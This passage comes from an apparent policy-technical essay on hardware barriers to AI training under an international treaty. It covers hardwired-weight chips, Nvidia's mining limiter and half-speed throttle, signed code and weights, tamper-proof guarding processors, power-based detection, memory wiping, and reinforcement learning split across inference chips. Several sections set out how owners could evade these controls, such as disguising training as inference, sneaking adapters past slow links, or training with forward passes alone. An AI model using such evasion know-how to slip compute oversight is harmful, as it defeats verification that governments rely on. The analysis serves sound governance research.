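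If a treaty had removed the GPUs, the owner might still train an adapter on the HC1 with forward passes alone, by making small changes to the adapter's weights and comparing the errors. The most accurate forward-only run that Chaubard and colleagues reported on OPT-13B used 179,000 passes, each on 16 examples, or 286 million tokens if each example has 100 tokens. If the HC1 reads text as fast as it writes it, processing them would take less than five hours. Loading a new 84 MB adapter before every pass would add about 40 minutes, even over a link a tenth as fast as the H100's connection to its host.

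This estimate assumes that a similar run would work on an adapter for Llama and that the chip reports the model's probabilities, which the software needs to calculate an error. If the chip returned only text, the owner could score the answers and use evolution strategies instead. EGGROLL's copies of a model each differ from the original by something like an adapter, but the method adds many of these differences to the weights, and their sum takes too many numbers to store as an adapter. On the HC1, the software would instead have to make small changes to the adapter's own numbers and keep them there.

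Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, trained a small rewritable part behind a frozen network. The frozen part, an image-recognition network, reduced each picture to 32 numbers. They ran it in software but suggest it could be in ROM. Two-layer networks of up to 8,064 memristors, a type of resistive memory cell, then learned to tell four species of bear apart. Two forward-only methods reached 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation. The task is far smaller than anything a language model does, and software did the multiplications for the two-layer networks, but the memristors physically stored every update.

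Placing the trainable part last also makes its exact gradients easier to compute, because they do not have to pass back through the frozen layers. The missing path for transposed weights therefore does not matter, and the owner only needs to read out the frozen part's activations.

### How small the rewritable memory would have to be

The size of an adapter depends on its rank, the width of its two thin tables. For a table with *m* inputs and *n* outputs, an adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (*m* + *n*) weights. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has seven large tables, whose inputs and outputs add up to 81,920. A rank-16 adapter for all seven therefore has 1.31 million weights per layer, or 42 million across the model's 32 layers, which is 0.5% of the model's 8 billion weights.

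A manufacturer could try to prevent adapters by providing too little rewritable memory for them, but the chip needs such memory for the KV cache, which takes 131 KB per token for this model at 16 bits per number.

| Rank of the adapter | Weights | Size at 16 bits per weight | Length of text whose KV cache takes the same space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 168 million | 336 MB | 2,560 tokens |
| 16 | 42 million | 84 MB | 640 tokens |
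| 1 | 2.6 million | 5 MB | 40 tokens |

A chip that can store as little as one page of conversation can therefore store a useful adapter. Even a rank-1 adapter might be enough for a narrow task, since Malladi and colleagues cite fine-tuning that varied fewer than 200 numbers.

The manufacturer would have to leave out the adapter circuit instead, and allow the SRAM to hold only keys and values. Prefix tuning might still be possible. In this method, training produces keys and values that don't come from any real text, and software loads them into the cache ahead of the user's prompt. To prevent this, the chip would have to compute every cache entry itself from tokens.

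Liu and colleagues' system has a similar gap. It has no adapters, which they leave to future work, but it stores the tables that turn tokens into numbers in ordinary high-bandwidth memory. GPT-oss has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and a width of 2,880, so one table has about 580 million weights. An owner who could write to that memory could train more than ten times as many weights as there are in the rank-16 adapter for Llama.

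A limit on rewritable memory can still restrict how much an adapter changes the model. With enough memory, an adapter could store the difference between the fixed weights and any others the owner wanted, completely replacing the model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that could require an adapter of rank 4,096. A rank-16 adapter can make only a small fraction of the possible changes, although those may include the ones that matter for a particular task.

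### What customers would give up

Much of a hardwired chip's appeal comes from adapters. Wang and colleagues note that Apple uses one base model with different adapters for different tasks, which avoids storing a separate model for each. Guan and colleagues also want adapters so that owners can correct manufacturing defects and errors in the fixed model. Without adapters, a harmful behavior or a vulnerability to certain kinds of prompts would remain until the customer bought new chips.

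Even with adapters, the customer is tied to one model. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that Llama 3.1 8B came out in mid-2024 and also runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. Bajic acknowledges that rounding the weights so coarsely makes the HC1's answers somewhat worse than a GPU's, but he expects the next generation's 4-bit format to help.

Some designers fix only the architecture in hardware and let the owner load the weights. *Exstill* (2026) describes one such chip, noting that a chip hardwired for one model is "obsolete the moment the model changes". This design keeps much of the efficiency of a hardwired chip but doesn't prevent the owner from storing updated weights.

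A large saving might persuade customers to accept a fixed model. Liu and colleagues calculate that their system, with new weights every year, would cost $275 million over three years, about half as much as a cluster of 10,000 H100s with equivalent output. But the comparison uses their measurement of only 45 tokens per second on an H100. GPT-oss uses about 5 billion weights per token, or roughly 3 GB, which an H100 can read from memory about 1,000 times a second. At that speed, 450 H100s would match the cluster and cost about $24 million at the paper's prices. The hardwired system would then save money only if the manufacturer could spread its initial cost over many copies.

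### Memory that wears out

Some kinds of memory can be rewritten only a limited number of times, including flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recommend stacking flash beside AI processors to give them about ten times as much memory for weights. The rewrite limit would hardly matter for inference, which never rewrites the weights.

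Estimates of how many writes a cell can withstand vary widely. *SlipStream* (2026) gives 10,000 to 100,000 for flash. For resistive memory, *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022) gives 100,000. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes more than a million as realistic. *Spiking Neural Networks for Inference and Learning* (2019) reports 10,000 to 10 billion, depending on the material, and *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* cites cells that reached a trillion.

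| Memory | Writes per cell | Fine-tuning runs of 625 updates | Pre-training runs of a million updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 10,000 to 100,000 | 16 to 160 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Resistive memory, typical estimates | 100,000 to 1 million | 160 to 1,600 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Phase-change memory | 10 million | 16,000 | 10 |
| Magnetic memory (MRAM) | 10¹⁵ | effectively unlimited | a billion |
| SRAM | more than 10¹⁶ | effectively unlimited | more than 10 billion |

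The 625 updates are from Malladi and colleagues' fine-tuning of OPT-13B with Adam, and the million are from the pre-training of Llama 405B. If every update rewrites every cell, flash would wear out long before pre-training ended but would survive many rounds of fine-tuning. Forward-only fine-tuning with MeZO wears out cells faster, because it changes the weights about three times in each of its 20,000 steps. One such run could use up more than half the life of even the better flash.

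The owner can avoid wearing out the flash by keeping the working copy of the weights in other memory, provided the multipliers can also read from there. Ma and Patterson's proposal allows this because the chip needs ordinary memory beside the flash for the KV cache, which changes constantly and would wear flash out. They list a stack of high-bandwidth memory at 48 GB. Even with only one stack per chip, 135 chips could hold Llama 405B's standard training state, and the owner could leave the flash unused until training was finished.

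A large installation could even keep the working weights in flash. *FlashAccel* (2026) models a processor with 1,152 GB of flash, so 128 of them could hold 182 copies of Llama 405B's 16-bit weights. If the software wrote each new version of the weights to the least-used cells, a million updates would write to each cell only about 5,500 times, so wear would not stop the owner from pre-training this model. At the paper's peak write speed, saving one version would take less than a thirtieth of a second, compared with about six seconds for a training step on a pod of 128 H100s.

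The write limit is harder to avoid when the memory cells do the multiplying, as in some resistive chips. Keeping a copy of the weights elsewhere does not help, because the new weights must be written into the array before the next forward pass. If the cells last for 100,000 writes, a run of a million updates would wear out ten sets of chips. This is a cost barrier, but a smaller one than the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart want.

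Small updates may also wear out cells less than full rewrites do. *PANTHER* (2019), which describes a training chip made of resistive memory, assumes that an average update changes a cell by 5% and estimates that the chip would last six years at 1,000 training runs a year. Each run has about 1.6 million updates, which implies more than 9 billion over the chip's life. In a direct test, Renaudineau and colleagues applied 1.5 million weak pulses to each of four cells, fully resetting them after every 5,000, and the cells still responded gradually at the end. Four cells are too few to show how billions would behave, but each received more pulses than there were updates in Llama 405B's pre-training.

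The owner of a chip like CHIPSMORE could reduce wear further by collecting changes in the SRAM adapters and adding them to the resistive weights once every hundred updates. That would cut writes to the resistive weights a hundredfold, if a thin adapter could hold a hundred updates' changes without harming the model.

### How far the barrier reaches

Hardwired weights physically prevent a chip's owner from fine-tuning those weights or pre-training a new model in them, however much time or money the owner has. Better software could not get around this, though it might get around a limit on precision or on links between chips. Memory that wears out is a much weaker barrier, because it allows fine-tuning and leaves several ways to pre-train.

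Adapters are the main exception, because the owner of a hardwired chip that accepts them can specialise its model. Forward-only training might let the owner do this without any other AI chip. Removing the adapter circuit would make specialisation harder, but the manufacturer would also have to protect the cache and any tables in rewritable memory.

An owner might also use the chip's other circuits to train a different model. Attention requires multipliers that accept changing numbers, and an ordinary computer could store the new model's weights. In Liu and colleagues' design, the attention unit occupies 28 of each chip's 827 square millimetres. The units on all 16 chips together have about half the area of one H100. Even if they matched the H100's speed for their area and the owner could program them freely, one 16-chip system would need about 140 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft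 treaty's limit. But 140 systems could do it in a year, so the barrier to training a separate model is cost, unless the attention circuit can run only its own fixed sequence of operations.

Hardwiring would also let the factory control which models the chips run. A state that supplied such chips as a reward for joining an agreement could choose the model, and the recipient would need new chips to run a different one. Inspectors would have to check the weights before the factory made the masks, because a dangerous model could not be changed once it was built into the chips. They would also have to look for models like TinT, whose forward pass can train another model supplied in the prompt.

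## Locks and throttles meant to make a chip refuse a workload

A hardwired chip can run only the model built into it. A lock is more flexible because it only disables training on a chip that could otherwise do it. Two features of Nvidia's gaming cards give some idea of how well a lock might work. One slowed a particular workload when the card's software recognised it, and the other slows a basic operation whatever the card is doing.

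### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2020 and 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum bought up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for games. Mining repeats one fixed calculation over and over. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect this calculation and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia hoped miners would leave the card to gamers and buy a separate product line. A company spokesman, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, said a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the program that controls the card) would stop anyone from removing the limiter.

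Nvidia itself caused the first failure within weeks. According to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, the company admitted in mid-March 2021 that it had released a driver containing internal code that switched the limiter off. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. That May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made cards of three more models, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

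Mining software first got the limited cards back to about 70% of full speed. In May 2022, the software company NiceHash announced that it could fully unlock some of them, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080* describes a test in which one card went from at most 88 million calculations per second to 117 million. Nvidia had meanwhile introduced a third version of the limiter. NiceHash got cards with that version to 90% of full speed within the year, as Tom's Hardware reported in *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

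The limiter therefore remained partly effective for about a year. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that Nvidia quietly dropped it in October 2022, after Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining. The article attributes the cards becoming affordable again to that change and a crash in cryptocurrency prices, not to the limiter.

Ethereum mining was easy to recognise compared with AI training. Every miner had to run the same published algorithm, because the network would have rejected any other result. An AI developer can choose among many optimizers, number formats and ways of estimating a gradient, as long as the model improves. The people who defeated the limiter also had far fewer resources than a state, and could at most double their speed by doing so. But a treaty could add inspections, which Nvidia could not, and governments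 might put more effort into security than a company protecting the supply of gaming cards. Neither measure would have prevented the mistake of March 2021, when Nvidia itself released software that disabled the limiter.

### Half-speed sums on gaming cards

Nvidia's gaming cards also have a throttle that does not need to recognise anything. Their matrix multipliers run at half speed when they add up 16-bit products in 32-bit accumulators. Nvidia gives these peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second, in *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025):

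| Card | Matrix multipliers, 16-bit sums | Matrix multipliers, 32-bit sums | General-purpose units, 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 142.3 | 71.2 | 35.6 |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 165.2 | 82.6 |
| RTX 5090 | 419 | 209.5 | 104.8 |

The throttle slows training more than inference, which can often use 16-bit sums, as AnandTech's *The NVIDIA Titan V Deep Learning Deep Dive* explains. In a test of training on photographs, 3DTested found that an older gaming card with half-speed sums was much slower than a similar card without the throttle. The gap was smaller than the half-speed sums would suggest, because much of the work in training doesn't depend on them.

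Disguising a training run does not get around this kind of throttle. But the throttle also slows permitted work, such as running a model in BF16, because Nvidia lists only 32-bit sums for that format.

Nvidia also could not make the penalty much larger. If it removed 32-bit sums from the multipliers altogether, the owner could do the same arithmetic on the card's general-purpose units. These run at a quarter of the multipliers' full 16-bit speed in all three cards, so the slowdown would be about fourfold. The throttle also seems not to slow 4-bit products. The RTX 5090 multiplies these four times as fast as 8-bit ones when both use 32-bit sums, while halving the number of bits usually only doubles the speed. Training mostly in 4 bits, as Nvidia did with Nemotron 3 Ultra, would therefore avoid much of the penalty.

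People still train AI on gaming cards despite their half-speed sums. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought the cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B over the internet also used consumer cards.

### What treaty proposals include

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Five would limit the bandwidth or latency of links between chips. Only two would limit the speed or precision of a chip's arithmetic, and Aaron Scher is the first author of both. Four include a kill switch, and three include licences that the chip's firmware checks. Seven call for on-site inspectors, so at most one would rely on the chip alone.

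Scher and Thiergart rated a range of locks and monitoring methods in November 2024:

| Measure | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips run only code on an approved list | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Chips run only jobs that a regulator has signed | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Chips block training operations such as the backward pass | Low | 2–15 years |
| A guarding processor monitors or restricts each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
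| Monitors watch for changes to the weights in memory | Medium | Under 3 years |
| Monitors compare power draw and similar signals with those of approved jobs | High | Under 2 years |

### Approved code

The most direct lock against training would be a list of forbidden operations. Scher and Thiergart think such a list may be impossible because the backward pass is mathematically so similar to permitted work. To enforce the list, a regulator would have to replace the chip's software with approved libraries and stop developers from writing code outside them.

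Listing what the chip may run would be simpler. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a regulator that certifies the exact code for running a 70-billion-weight Llama model on a particular Nvidia server. The regulator would sign the code with a secret key, and the chip would hold a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them. If the owner changed a single instruction, the signature would no longer match and the program would not start.

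With this method, the chip only has to verify a signature. The harder job is the regulator's, which is to decide in advance whether a program could be used for training. The regulator could not approve a general program for multiplying matrices, since that would be enough to compute gradients. An approved program would have to carry out the whole forward pass in a fixed order and return only the output.

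A company would need a new signature for each new model design, bug fix or speed improvement in its software, and waiting for it would disrupt ordinary service. The regulator might also need to see much of a developer's code, which governments and companies regard as some of their most sensitive information. Signing each job separately would give the regulator more control but add to the delays.

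### Signed weights

Even approved code could carry out training if the owner could choose the weights, because a model like TinT trains a smaller model during its own forward pass. A regulator could prevent this by signing the weights as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a related arrangement in which weights leave a chip only in encrypted form and only certain other chips can decrypt them. This would mainly protect models from theft and keep their safeguards in place. But if a chip accepted only weights encrypted by an approved source, its owner could not load a model trained elsewhere.

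A signature that the chip checks only at loading does not prevent training. The owner could load an approved model and then change its weights in memory, which would not trigger another check. To prevent this, the chip would have to make the memory holding the weights read-only or keep checking it. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring memory for changed values, since inference does not change the weights, but they say it is unclear how this would work or how reliable it would be. The KV cache changes constantly during inference, often in the same memory, so the monitor would have to distinguish weights from other data.

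An owner who controls the code can blur the distinction between weights and activations. On Apple's Neural Engine, maderix supplied the weights as ordinary input data. Requiring signed weights would therefore work only if the code that determines which numbers the chip treats as weights also had to be approved.

Together, the two locks would do much of what hardwiring does while still letting the owner switch to another approved model. However, customers would need permission for every fine-tuned version and every adapter. If the regulator let customers load adapters without permission, they could train one on other hardware, or perhaps on the chip itself using only forward passes.

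### A guarding processor in a tamper-proof enclosure

Something the owner cannot alter has to check these signatures. Petrie and colleagues propose FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which places each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, and can read all the data and instructions that go in and out, along with some of what happens inside the chip. It can also encrypt the chip's traffic, sign reports about the chip's work, and block jobs that break a set of rules.

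If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. The manufacturer could also have it blow many tiny fuses, which would make the AI chip permanently useless. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit independent of the guarding processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarding processor would need a firmware update regularly, for example every three months, and would stop the AI chip from working if the update did not arrive. The power to change the rules could belong to the owner, a government, or several governments acting together.

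FlexHEG is a way to enforce a rule, but someone still has to write a rule that separates training from inference. Some of the rules that Petrie and colleagues suggest avoid this by limiting the size of a cluster or requiring a licence for very large computations. Others limit the computation used to train a model, so the guarding processor would have to identify which work counts as training. It could examine the chip's operations, compare the chip's memory with what the owner declared, or refer the question to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart observe that existing proposals concentrate on how to monitor or restrict a chip, and that more work is needed on how to choose the grounds for doing so.

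Customers might notice little while everything works, but a missed update would stop the chip, and a false alarm from the enclosure could destroy it. Whoever controls the updates could also shut down another country's AI services. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore urge caution with verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

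FlexHEG is still mostly a design. Scher and Thiergart think a version added beside existing chips could be ready in less than two years, while building the same security into the AI chips themselves would take perhaps three to five years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules.

The enclosure would have to withstand a state that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not planted a secret weakness during manufacture. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that people will probably be able to get around such mechanisms until security improves substantially. They recommend paying skilled attackers to test the mechanisms first.

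### Recognising training from measurements

A guarding processor or an outside sensor might detect training from its physical effects. Inference alternates between reading prompts, which keeps the multipliers busy, and writing replies, which leaves many of them idle, so its power draw and utilisation (the share of a chip's computing capacity in use) can follow a distinctive pattern. In a large training run, thousands of chips start and pause together. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that power use during Llama 405B's training sometimes jumped or fell by tens of megawatts at once.

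Numerical precision is a poorer signal. Scher and Thiergart considered it unreliable in 2024 because developers had trained large models in 8 bits, and training in 4 bits has since made it even less useful.

The classifiers that Ansari describes, which recognised training with 95% accuracy when owners cooperated, would be useful for deciding which data centres to inspect but less suitable for controlling a lock. If such a classifier also misjudged 5% of inference jobs, the lock would block 50 of every 1,000 legitimate ones.

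Owners who want to hide a training run can also change what the sensors measure. Scher and Thiergart think that imitating inference might make training less efficient and raise its cost by around 20%. That would turn a 30-day run into a 36-day one, which a state could easily accept. The 20% is a rough illustration, but even the doubling in their other example is tiny compared with the hundredfold penalty they want.

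They propose calibrating the sensors first. The operator of a data centre would run its most common permitted jobs while inspectors read the code and recorded power draw, network traffic and other signals. After that, inspectors would need only the signals, as long as these stayed close to the recorded pattern. The classifier would then only have to detect when a known data centre departed from that pattern, rather than recognise every possible kind of training on unfamiliar machines.

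Checking workloads against recorded inference patterns should make it harder to disguise training as inference, but nobody knows how stable the patterns would be from month to month. Inspectors would need to see the code again after every major change, and they might struggle to confirm that the chip was running that code. An owner might also find a way to train within the recorded pattern, though probably at a higher cost than imitating inference in general.

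Baker and colleagues describe a different use of power meters, in which inspectors check the chips' total computing against the jobs the owner declared. They would rerun a sample of those jobs on trusted machines, calculate how much computing all the declared jobs should have needed, and compare that with the total implied by the sensors. Any hidden training would have to fit into the difference, which can be large even when the owner is honest. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory but takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ because the chips recompute activations. An owner who falsely claimed to recompute could use a third of the chips' operations for something else.

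The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that the accounts would have to cover more than 95% of the computation. Its author assumes that a state could hide about 5% of its chips in secret data centres anyway, so leaving another few percent unexplained would add little to what it could hide. The author thinks such accounting is probably practical but says nobody has demonstrated a robust version.

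### Wiping the memory

Another method from the same essay would disrupt training without needing to recognise it. Training has to carry its updated weights forward from step to step, whereas inference can always restart from the original model. If inspectors regularly had all memory erased and only an approved model reloaded, training would lose its progress.

To check that the owner had really erased the memory, inspectors would have the chips fill it with random-looking data:

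1. The inspectors send a seed from which the chips generate the data. The calculation is slow enough that the chips cannot produce the data on demand.
2. They ask randomly chosen chips for parts of the data. A chip can answer quickly only if it has the data in memory.
3. They calculate the same parts from the seed and compare.
4. The owner loads an approved model through a fast connection, and service resumes.

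The data would have to fill almost all the memory. The essay considers a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each, or 19,200 GB in total. A hidden 1 GB model would take up about 0.005% of that, so inspectors would need to account for more than 99.99%. They might not know about every piece of memory in the rack, especially memory that only the firmware can reach. The author therefore rates wiping as "maybe impractical" and knew of no prototype that met the requirements.

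The essay calls for wipes every few minutes, which could be very disruptive. Sixteen H100s running Llama 405B have about 470 GB left for KV caches, enough for about 910,000 tokens. Reloading the model would take about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. The chips would then have to rebuild their caches by reprocessing the text of every interrupted conversation, which would take another three minutes at the 5,000 tokens per second that Meta measured, if the caches had been full. With a wipe every five minutes, the service would spend most of its time recovering. It could not save the caches and reload them, because an owner could hide trained weights in the saved data. A service that handled short requests would lose much less, since it could finish them before each wipe.

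The interval between wipes has to be short because the owner could otherwise send the results of training out before a wipe and bring them back afterwards. Wiping therefore also needs a slow connection to the outside. The essay assumes 100 KB per second, at which Llama 405B's 16-bit weights would take about three months to send. Small adapters are harder to stop. At that speed, the owner could send a 5 MB rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B in less than a minute and a rank-16 adapter in about 14 minutes.

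The author is most concerned about a developer who updates a model in a secret data centre and uses the monitored chips to generate the model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks. Each time the chips were wiped, the developer would have to send the latest version of the model to them again. Even a 3 GB part of a larger model would take more than eight hours to send at 100 KB per second, so frequent wipes would erase it long before it fully arrived. A model made of independent 5 MB parts could get through, but the author knew of no one who had divided a near-frontier model so finely without making it much worse.

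## Training that consists largely of inference, and models that learn in use

Laboratories already divide reinforcement learning between data centres in much the way the essay on wiping memory warns about. Many of the chips involved only run the model and never compute a gradient, so chips that cannot train could replace them.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model is learning to solve math problems whose answers a program can check. It generates four attempts at one problem, and the program scores the one correct attempt 1 and the others 0. The average score is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The training chips run a forward and a backward pass on each attempt and multiply its gradient by the difference between its score and the average. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others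 slightly less likely. The chips that generated the attempts then load the new weights and generate more.

Real steps are much larger. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid et al., 2025) describes steps of 256 problems with 16 attempts each, and up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. If all the attempts at a problem get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so many developers discard such groups and generate more. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a job that generated 5.7 times as many attempts in one step as the batch needed.

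Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, or a quarter if the chips recompute activations. But GPUs use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating, compared with 30 to 50% when training, according to *Ban the H20*, Somala's essay on export controls. At 10% and 40%, a chip spends as long generating a token as training on it with recomputation. Discarded attempts, and time lost waiting for the longest attempts to finish, can then raise generation's share of chip time well above half.

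### The share of chips that only run the model

Developers often assign separate chips to generating attempts and computing updates, and publish the split. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), volunteers around the world generated attempts for a 32-billion-weight model, while a trusted central cluster computed the updates. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a week-long run at Alibaba with more than 3,000 GPUs. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes using 512 GPUs to train a model to operate a computer, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers runs with only 24. The largest of these runs used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and is described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection.

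| Run | Generating chips for each training chip | Share of chips generating |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 4.5 (ratio of computation) | 82% |
| Alibaba's production run | 5 | 83% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 2.75 | 73% |
| Qwen-CUA | 1 | 50% |
| Instella-MoE | 2 | 67% |
| Beam | 3.9 to 5.4 | 80 to 84% |

Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 GPU-days. Reinforcement learning took about 294,000 GPU-days. The inference used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning took 55 to 58% of the GPU time across the two stages.

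Measurements of running time vary more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites figures of about 70%, 85% and over 90% for generation's share in systems where each update waits for the attempts to finish. But in one RollArt test, in which a model learned to fix software, generation took only 54% of each step, training 23%, and setting up the software environments 15%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training took about as long as generation. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the training chips worked for 1,013 seconds per step and waited 331 seconds for attempts.

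Developers can also change the balance between generation and training. *REVO* (2026) studies a related method in which a second model scores the attempts. It used each batch for ten updates, which cut generation from about 70% of the time to 32%. An owner with few training chips could do the opposite, generating many attempts and training only on the most useful. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow anyway, because models succeed less often at harder problems and must make more attempts to learn from them.

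### How often new weights must arrive

The generating chips usually receive new weights after every update. In INTELLECT-3 this happened about every 25 minutes, and the chips loaded the new weights partway through their attempts. Qwen-CUA's training run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes, and its generating chips were allowed to be at most four versions behind. In tests on a small model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training on attempts generated with weights up to four steps old worked as well as training on fresh ones. During their main runs, they sent 62 GB of weights to the volunteers in about 14 minutes while training continued.

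Later systems send only the weights that have changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains why so few weights change. Reinforcement learning typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, but neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.00012 apart near 0.02. A weight of that size therefore needs about 40 steps in the same direction to reach the next number. Sending only the changes makes each transfer about 79 times smaller without losing any information, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of about a hundredfold.

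Cursor, which makes programming software, has used the idea commercially. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each update to a trillion-weight model was a few gigabytes. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the updates from ordinary cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the training cluster.

Even these small updates would take a long time to send over the 1 Mb/s connection that Scher and Thiergart propose for each pod. For Llama 405B, a 79-fold saving leaves about 10 GB per update, which would take 23 hours to arrive. A thousand updates would take about two and a half years. The owner could train an adapter instead. A rank-1 adapter for all of the model's large weight matrices would take up about 78 MB and arrive in ten minutes. The attempts are text, so they could leave the pod the same way replies to customers do.

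Generation is hard to tell from ordinary service in other ways too. In ROSE, GPUs that were serving users also used their spare capacity to generate attempts, without breaching the limits on response times. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests, the serving GPUs used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. The attempts differ from ordinary service because the model keeps changing. A lock that accepts only signed weights would expose these changes, since the owner would need a signature for every version.

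### The argument over Nvidia's H20

American export rules have already had this problem, because they limited arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with them. It performs 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989.5 trillion for the H800, but has a larger and faster memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued in 2025 that the rules should cover such chips, and suggested adding memory speed to the criteria. It said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and that reinforcement learning and synthetic data had made inference critical to developing frontier models.

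Tests of the H20 largely support the argument. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that, at rental prices, the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 for generation, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 for training. *StreamRL* (2025) moved generation to H20s in another data centre and did 23 to 31% more work for the same hardware cost.

RollArt found, however, that which chips were faster depended on the task. When a task involved many exchanges, so that the model mostly processed input, two H800s finished in as little as 53% of the time that six H20s took, at about the same total cost. For tasks with few exchanges and long replies, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s.

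The H20 can also train models, and a threefold cost penalty would hardly stop a state from using it that way. IFP thinks Tencent may have trained a large model on H20s. But the argument would also apply to a chip that could not train at all, as long as its owner could load new weights. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) presents Google's TPU 8i as a system for this combination of inference and reinforcement learning.

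### Writing data for another model

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the output of another, the teacher. The simplest version is ordinary fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote, which is a form of synthetic data. For example, Senghaas and colleagues fine-tuned their model before reinforcement learning on about 217 billion tokens, largely problems with worked reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

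DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token and the student uses 12 billion. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on one takes about six, so writing that much text and training on it each take about 1.6 × 10²² operations. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s could do the training in about four weeks, if a memory-saving optimizer made the 106-billion-weight student fit in their memory. The draft treaty would require monitoring for a training run of this size, but it lets people keep that many chips outside monitored facilities.

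The teacher's weights never change, so even a hardwired chip can generate the data. At 17,000 tokens per second, one Taalas HC1 would need about five months to generate 217 billion tokens, and a hundred would need a day and a half. The small Llama model hardwired into the HC1 would be a poor teacher for a frontier model, but the larger models that Taalas plans to hardwire would be better. Different owners can also split the work easily, because they need to share only text. In July 2025, Prime Intellect, the company behind the INTELLECT models, announced a collaboratively generated set of four million reasoning traces.

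Somala describes how this could build on itself. A reasoning model writes data that improves a base model, developers turn the improved model into a stronger reasoning model, and that model writes better data.

A model with fixed weights can also score attempts. In one stage of Instella-MoE's training, the student wrote the attempts and a teacher scored them. In other systems, a separate model acts as a judge. The jobs need different things from a chip:

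| Job | Weights | What the chip receives | What it sends | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing data for another model | Fixed | Prompts | Text | No |
| Scoring another model's attempts | Fixed | Text | Scores or token probabilities | No |
| Writing attempts for a model in training | Reloaded after every update or every few | New weights or an adapter | Text | No |
| Updating the model | Rewritten at every update | Attempts and scores | New weights | Yes, or many forward passes |

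A hardwired chip can do the first two jobs. If it accepts adapters, as the HC1 does, it can also generate attempts while other chips train the adapter.

Low precision doesn't prevent generation either, although the generating and training chips have to compute nearly the same probability for each token. Senghaas and colleagues warn that unaddressed differences can crash a run after several days. For the layers that hold most of Composer 2's weights, Cursor ran the training chips' forward pass in 4 bits to match the generating chips. It used 8 bits for the backward pass, which ran only on the training chips.

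### Models that learn in use

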